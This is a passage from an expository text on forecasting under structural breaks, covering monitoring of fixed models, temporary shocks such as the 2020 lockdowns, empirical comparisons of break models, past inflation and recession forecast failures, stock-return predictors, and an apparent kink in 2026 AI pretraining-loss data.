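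Because re-estimation hides breaks from a test, the forecaster should monitor a second copy of the model with coefficients fixed at their historical values. *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) introduced monitoring procedures based on OLS residuals that work this way.

A sensible routine is to forecast each period by averaging forecasts over estimation windows, and to monitor the fixed copy alongside. After an alarm, the forecaster looks for a cause, dates the break and considers an intercept correction. The forecaster can restart monitoring immediately with the post-break model, as Eklund and colleagues suggest in their 2011 version, although the new historical period will be very short at first.

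### Temporary shocks

An alarm does not show that the change will last. Groen and colleagues point out that a temporary event can look like a shift in the mean, for instance when a variable missing from the model moves sharply. In the extreme case of the 2020 lockdowns, US GDP fell by about 8 percent in the second quarter and rose by nearly as much in the third.

Suppose quarterly growth had averaged 0.5 percent over the 40 quarters before the 8 percent fall in the second quarter. A forecaster who treated the fall as a lasting break and started a new estimation window there would have predicted another fall of 8 percent. Growth was 7.8 percent in the third quarter, so the error would have been about 16 points. A forecaster who kept the old mean would have missed by about 7 points. An intercept correction or a random-walk forecast would have made the same 16-point error.

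The two quarters continue to distort the model if they stay in the estimation sample. In a regression of growth on its previous value, a fall of 8 percent followed by a rise of 7.8 percent can change a lag coefficient of 0.3 to about −0.4. The model would then predict a bad quarter after every good one. The two quarters also raise the estimated error standard deviation from 0.6 to about 1.9, so a later break would have to be about three times as large to trigger an alarm.

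Fast detectors are more sensitive to such shocks. In this example, the stacked detector raises an alarm in the second quarter of 2020, with a ratio of 2.1 against a critical value of 1.202. Chu's detector reaches 2.2, below its boundary of 2.5, and falls to 0.3 when growth rebounds.

When large errors have a clear outside cause that is likely to end, the forecaster should keep the old coefficients and remove the influence of the affected quarters. An indicator variable that equals 1 in a single quarter and 0 otherwise removes that quarter's influence by absorbing its whole error. A model with one lag needs indicators for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2020, since the third-quarter figure is also the predictor for the fourth.

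When the cause is unclear, the forecaster can weight the two possibilities by their probabilities. Suppose the forecaster, after observation 10 of the worked series, assigns probability q to the mean staying at 6 and 1 − q to its returning to 3. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 3 + 3q, which is 4.5 when q = 0.5. The forecaster then updates q with each new observation. If observations 11 and 12 are both close to 6, q should rise quickly towards 1. If they are both close to 3, the forecaster should return to the old mean and leave observations 9 and 10 out of the next historical period.

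## How much breaks have damaged real forecasts

Researchers choose the size and duration of the breaks they simulate. Many real breaks are small, reverse within a few years or affect only the error variance, so forecasting gains in simulations are a poor guide to gains in practice. Comparisons of forecasting methods across many real series, and episodes in which forecasts failed, provide better evidence.

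### Comparisons across many series

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, examined how common instability is among the relationships that forecasters use. They took 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993 (420 observations each) and used each series to predict each of the others, which gave 5,700 forecasting relationships. They applied a battery of stability tests to these and to regressions of each series on its own past, and found widespread instability in both groups. The published version (1996) describes the instability as substantial in a significant fraction of the models.

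The 5,700 results are not independent, because a break in one series can disturb all 150 relationships in which it appears. A test at the 10 percent level would also reject stability in about 570 relationships even if all were stable. Still, later work has supported Stock and Watson's conclusion that instability is common.

They then compared forecasts from sixteen models. The adaptive ones, especially those whose coefficients drift a little every period, had limited success in beating autoregressions with fixed or regularly re-estimated coefficients.

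Sample length partly explains this, because a test on 420 observations can detect breaks that hardly matter for the forecast. In the mean-only model, the sup-Wald test detects a mid-sample shift of 0.29 error standard deviations about half the time. If the forecaster knew the break date and discarded all the earlier data, the MSFE would fall by only 1.8 percent.

#### Sixty series, four ways to model a break

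Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. The quarterly series include averages of the monthly ones, so the study covers 39 distinct variables. About three quarters of the 60 series had at least one break. Nine quarterly and three monthly series had no break under either of the two models that date breaks.

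The error variance changed the most, and the coefficient on the previous value was more stable. In one of the models for industrial production growth, the estimated error variance was 1.38 up to 1960, 0.17 from then until the end of 1982, and 0.05 afterwards, while the coefficient on the previous value rose from 0.40 to 0.52 and then 0.70. Much of the instability in such a series affects the forecast interval far more than the forecast itself.

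Bauwens and colleagues compared four families of models that allow for breaks. Two of them divide the past into regimes and allow for new breaks during the forecast period. In one, the coefficients after a new break resemble the average of all past regimes, and in the other they resemble those of the latest regime. In the third family, the coefficients, the variance or both can change in any period. In the fourth, the coefficients drift all the time.

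The alternatives were autoregressions estimated on rolling or expanding windows, and a model with a drifting trend and changing volatility. Bauwens and colleagues call these "no-break" models because they contain no process that generates breaks, although a rolling window adapts to breaks.

The study estimated every model on the first 40 percent of the sample and forecast the rest, adding one observation at a time. It scored point forecasts by their typical error and the whole forecast distribution by the predictive likelihood, which is higher when the model gave more probability to values close to the actual outcome. The table shows how often a break model performed best.

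| Series and horizon | Best by typical error | Best by predictive likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, one quarter ahead | 85% | about 20% |
| Quarterly, four quarters ahead | 77% | about 20% |
| Monthly, one month ahead | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly, twelve months ahead | 67% | 0% |

Break models gave more accurate point forecasts in most comparisons, but by small margins. For the quarterly series, the best break model's typical error was on average 1.3 percent lower than the best no-break model's one quarter ahead and 1.9 percent lower four quarters ahead. For real GDP, the reductions were 1.1 and 0.6 percent.

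Bauwens and colleagues report that these average gains are not statistically significant, with a t-statistic of −0.79 at one quarter. But they divide the average by the standard deviation of the 39 differences instead of by the standard error of the average, which is about one-sixth as large. Dividing by the standard error gives a t-statistic of about −4.9. This overstates the evidence because the 39 series move together, but the gains, though small, are more consistent across series than the paper concludes.

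The comparison also overstates the accuracy of both groups, because it picks the best model from each after the outcomes are known. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which model to choose, and no family was consistently best. At one quarter ahead, the family with a chance of change in every period was best for 12 series, the drifting coefficients for 10, and the two regime models for 8 and 3. That first family also produced some of the worst forecasts, which were far from the outcomes for several series.

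The simple methods gave better forecast distributions. One quarter ahead, a rolling window was best for 21 of the 39 quarterly series. Bauwens and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the spread of the distributions. Their regime models forced the coefficients and the variance to change at the same time, although in some series only the variance seemed to change.

Giacomini and Rossi (2014) are more pessimistic in their literature review, *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*. They conclude that detecting a break and then estimating a model around it does not forecast well in practice, because the break date and the new coefficients are both uncertain. They do report that D'Agostino and his coauthors had success with a more flexible model of inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. With drifting coefficients and changing volatility, it gave more accurate point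 forecasts than models with fixed coefficients re-estimated on rolling or expanding windows.

### US output growth from 2007 to 2009

Averages over decades can hide the few years in which forecasts were worst. Rossi compares three-quarters-ahead forecasts of US output growth from the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the outcomes. Both were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007 but then badly underestimated the fall in output during the financial crisis, the survey more than the Federal Reserve. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery by more than the survey did.

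A stability test on data up to 2007 would not have helped. Giacomini and Rossi describe earlier work on US growth from 1953 to 1999, whose methods included the 1975 test of Brown, Durbin and Evans. That work found that mean growth was constant and that its variance fell in 1984. A forecaster who trusted both findings would have kept the usual growth forecast and drawn narrow intervals around it.

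Those intervals made the miss look worse. In Hansen's regression, the error standard deviation is 3.8 percentage points before 1983 and 2.2 points after. In the last quarter of 2008, output fell at an annual rate of more than 8 percent, about 11 points below an average growth rate of 3 percent. That gap is about three standard deviations using the pre-1983 figure and five using the later one. A forecaster in 2007 would have estimated an even smaller standard deviation for the later period, because Hansen's data include the crisis. The variance did fall, but discarding the older data left the forecaster with few examples of a severe recession.

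Jonathan Wright and Serena Ng found that some other variables could have helped to predict the recession, but not the ones that are useful in normal times. The term spread had predicted growth well in the early 1980s but had since lost its power. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, had become more useful. A forecaster could have seen from past data that the term spread was failing, but the data contained much less evidence that credit spreads would help, because recent recessions had not begun in the financial system.

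The slow recovery is closer to a structural break. If long-run growth fell by 1 point after the crisis, the shift would be 0.45 standard deviations, given an error standard deviation of 2.2 points. The OLS-CUSUM test would need about 150 quarters, half of them after the break, to have an even chance of detecting it. During the 19 years after the break, a forecaster who kept using the old average would have an MSFE about 20 percent too high.

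### Inflation in the 1970s and after 1980

US inflation forecasts failed for much longer than the forecasts that failed in 2008. Rossi found that the Federal Reserve's and the survey's forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A location shift produces one-sided errors of this kind.

A forecaster could have noticed the pattern from the errors alone. If forecasts are unbiased and an error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that ten errors in a row have the same sign is 1 in 512. Two-quarters-ahead forecasts overlap, so only every second error adds new information, and ten such errors take five years. A forecaster who started counting in 1980 would have had strong evidence of bias by 1985, about fifteen years before the overprediction ended. An intercept correction would have removed part of the bias.

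Knowing that past forecasts were too high isn't enough to decide what to predict next. US inflation fell after 1975 and then rose to a new peak by 1980, so in 1983, expecting low inflation to end was consistent with the most recent experience.

The change after 1980 also had a known cause, since the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply to bring inflation down. Rossi cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people adjust their decisions when policy changes, which changes the relationships in an econometric model. Because the date of a policy change comes from outside the series, a forecaster could have used it in an ordinary Chow test.

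Policy can also weaken a predictive relationship without any break in how the economy works. If a central bank uses unemployment to predict inflation and prevents every predicted rise, unemployment appears to have no predictive power. Rossi mentions this as one reason statistical models may fail to predict the variables that policymakers target.

The forecasters' relative accuracy also changed. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were mostly more precise than the survey's in the 1970s and 1980s, but the survey caught up during the 1990s and 2000s and eventually did better. Someone choosing between them on their record up to 1990 would have picked the Federal Reserve, which was about to lose its lead.

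### Inflation from 2021 to 2023

As in the 1970s, forecasts were too low when inflation began to surge after the pandemic. In December 2020, the median projection of Federal Reserve policymakers was that consumer prices would rise 1.8 percent during 2021. A year later, their median projection for 2022 was 2.6 percent. Prices rose between 5 and 6 percent in each year.

By the end of 2021, the forecast errors alone were a warning. The projection for 2021 had been too low by nearly 4 points, and adding that error to the projection for 2022 gives a little over 6 percent, close to the outcome. The same correction would have failed a year later. The median projection for 2023 was 3.1 percent and prices rose by just under 3 percent, so adding the previous error of about 3 points would have produced a forecast more than 3 points too high.

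An intercept correction thus improved forecasts in the first year and worsened them in the second. The shift had mostly reversed by then, which makes it a regime shift rather than a structural break, but a forecaster could not have distinguished the two from two annual errors with the same sign. Economists who expected the surge to pass were right that it was temporary but wrong about its size and duration.

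### Predictors of stock returns

Forecasts of stock returns fail in a different way, because their predictors stop working. Rossi summarizes many cases. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch found that most models that had predicted the US equity premium well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast it less accurately than the historical average return did. Pesaran and Timmermann found that oil prices were an important predictor of share prices in the 1970s but not afterward. Other researchers found predictability in only a few subsamples, or breaks in the regression coefficients. Exchange rate models also tend to predict well in some periods and not in others.

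Rossi's survey *Advances in Forecasting under Instability* (2013) finds the same pattern in forecasting research generally. Several predictors have statistically significant predictive content, but only sporadically, and it is unclear whether a forecaster can exploit it reliably. A good in-sample fit does not ensure good out-of-sample forecasts.

Tests are little use here because the predictors are weak. Suppose a predictor explains 1 percent of the variance of monthly stock returns. A regression needs about 380 months, or 32 years, for an even chance of finding the effect significant at the 5 percent level. If the effect then disappears, a Chow test at the true break date needs about 1,520 months, or 127 years, for an even chance of detecting the loss, with half the data before the change and half after.

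Missing the change does little damage by the usual measure, because continuing to use a predictor that has stopped working raises the MSFE by about 1 percent. Losing the predictor may matter more to an investor, because one that explains 1 percent of the variance can be profitable.

Chance is a simpler explanation than a break. Researchers have tried very many predictors, and some will fit the past by chance, then seem to stop working as soon as new data arrive, although no relationship ever existed. Rossi counts overfitting and repeated searches of the same data among the reasons why returns can seem predictable. A real pattern may also disappear because investors find it and trade on it, in which case forecasting itself causes the breakdown. These explanations are hard to distinguish using historical data, but all of them are reasons to use the historical average as a benchmark that any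 new predictor has to beat.

### A short series: the loss of AI models in training

All the series so far have decades of data, but a forecaster of technological progress may have only a dozen points and a suspected break near the end. In November 2026, the AI company OpenAI published such a series. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. The series gives the perplexity of OpenAI's base models, meaning models after their first and largest phase of training, on a fixed set of the company's own code.

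Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, meeting at a breakpoint in February 2026, to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022). Log perplexity falls by 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that appears on the chart.

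The factor of seven is the ratio of two fitted slopes. It measures the size of the change, not whether a single line or some other shape would fit about as well. The two-line fit estimates four parameters (a level, two slopes and a breakpoint) from at most 13 points. If the breakpoint was chosen because it fitted best, a formal test would also need bootstrap critical values that account for the search.

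On the fitted lines, the measure fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, more than in the whole period from 2022 to the breakpoint. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the data, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The internal model continues the fall beyond GPT-6.2, the latest released model in the series. The fit does not use this point, so it is a crude out-of-sample check, and it agrees in direction with the steeper line.

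Measurement is one reason for caution. Mowshowitz points out that the test set is small and that the models do not all use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units a model predicts. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, which could shift the scores without any change in ability. That was long before February 2026, so it could distort the first slope but does not obviously explain the kink. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

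For a forecast, the harder problem is identifying what kind of change took place. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests, based on public information, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this phase of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power in a few months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat.

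On that account, the series contains a one-time catch-up, and the rate of improvement afterwards could be anything. The measure would fall by 0.022 over the next year if the rate returned to the first slope, and by 0.156, about seven times as much, if the second slope lasted. Both paths fit the 2026 data. The first slope may also be unusually low because of the stall. In that case 0.022 understates the normal rate of progress, and the series does not go back far enough to show what that rate was.

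Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 scored similarly to GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so at least one older model lies well away from a smooth, slow trend. With so few points, one such model can noticeably change the fitted slope.

Comparing several curve shapes suits this problem better than choosing between one line and two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, including a straight line and one that steepens without limit, to four measures of what AI models can do, and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. These results make it harder to dismiss faster progress as a quirk of one data set, but they concern a different cause, so they don't show which slope the training loss will follow next. A forecaster who has to give a number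 now could average the two slopes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Are breaks the main cause of forecast failure?

Clements and Hendry, as cited by Bauwens and colleagues, think that breaks are a major reason for poor forecasts. The inflation record fits this view best. For two decades after 1980, the errors went mostly in one direction, which noise alone would not cause. The comparison of 60 series also partly supports it. Break models improved forecasts most at four quarters ahead, and the largest improvements there were for prices, wages and interest rates. The typical error was 8 percent lower for the GDP price index and for hourly earnings, 7 percent lower for consumer prices and 11 percent lower for the yield on highly rated corporate bonds. All of these rose in the 1970s and fell or slowed in the 1980s.

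The opposing view is that most breaks do little damage to forecasts and that simple methods are enough. Stock and Watson's results suggest this, as do the average gains of only 1 to 2 percent in the later study. Boot and Pick also found that only a third to a half of the breaks in monthly US data were large enough to affect the forecast. Break models were no more useful in the crisis years. From 2007 on, they gave the lowest typical error for 74 percent of the quarterly series at one quarter ahead, compared with 85 percent over the full forecast period.

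These comparisons measure how much a forecaster gains from modelling breaks, not how much damage breaks do. The two differ partly because the competing forecasts were mostly autoregressions, which already adapt to a break because they start from the latest value. In the earlier example, the mean shifts from 3 to 6 and the error variance is 0.6. A forecast that ignores the latest value is then 3 too low, and its MSFE is 16 times as large as before the shift. With a lag coefficient of 0.5, the forecast is 1.5 too low and the MSFE is 4.75 times as large. With a coefficient of 0.9, the forecast is only 0.3 too low and the MSFE rises by 15 percent, so a more elaborate break model can improve on it only slightly.

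The protection weakens with the forecast horizon. With the same coefficient of 0.9, a forecast four periods ahead is about 1 too low, three times the one-period bias. A forecaster predicting only the next month or quarter can therefore treat the second view as nearly right, but one predicting inflation or interest rates several years ahead has more reason to worry about shifts in the mean.

The other reason is that breaks after the forecast date hurt every method about equally, so they largely cancel out of any comparison. A study could therefore find no gain from break models even in a series whose worst errors all came from breaks. None of these comparisons separates the error due to breaks from the error due to ordinary noise, so the claim that breaks are the main cause of forecast failure is unproven if it means that breaks account for most of the error.

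If any sudden run of large errors counts as a break, then every forecast failure involves a break by definition. Forecasts of the 2008 recession and of inflation in 2021 and 2022 were among the worst failures on record, but both shocks had largely reversed within about three years, so methods that look for lasting changes would have been looking for the wrong kind of change. The strongest evidence that lasting breaks damage forecasts is still the long decline in inflation after 1980, when forecasters made one-sided errors for years and corrected too slowly.
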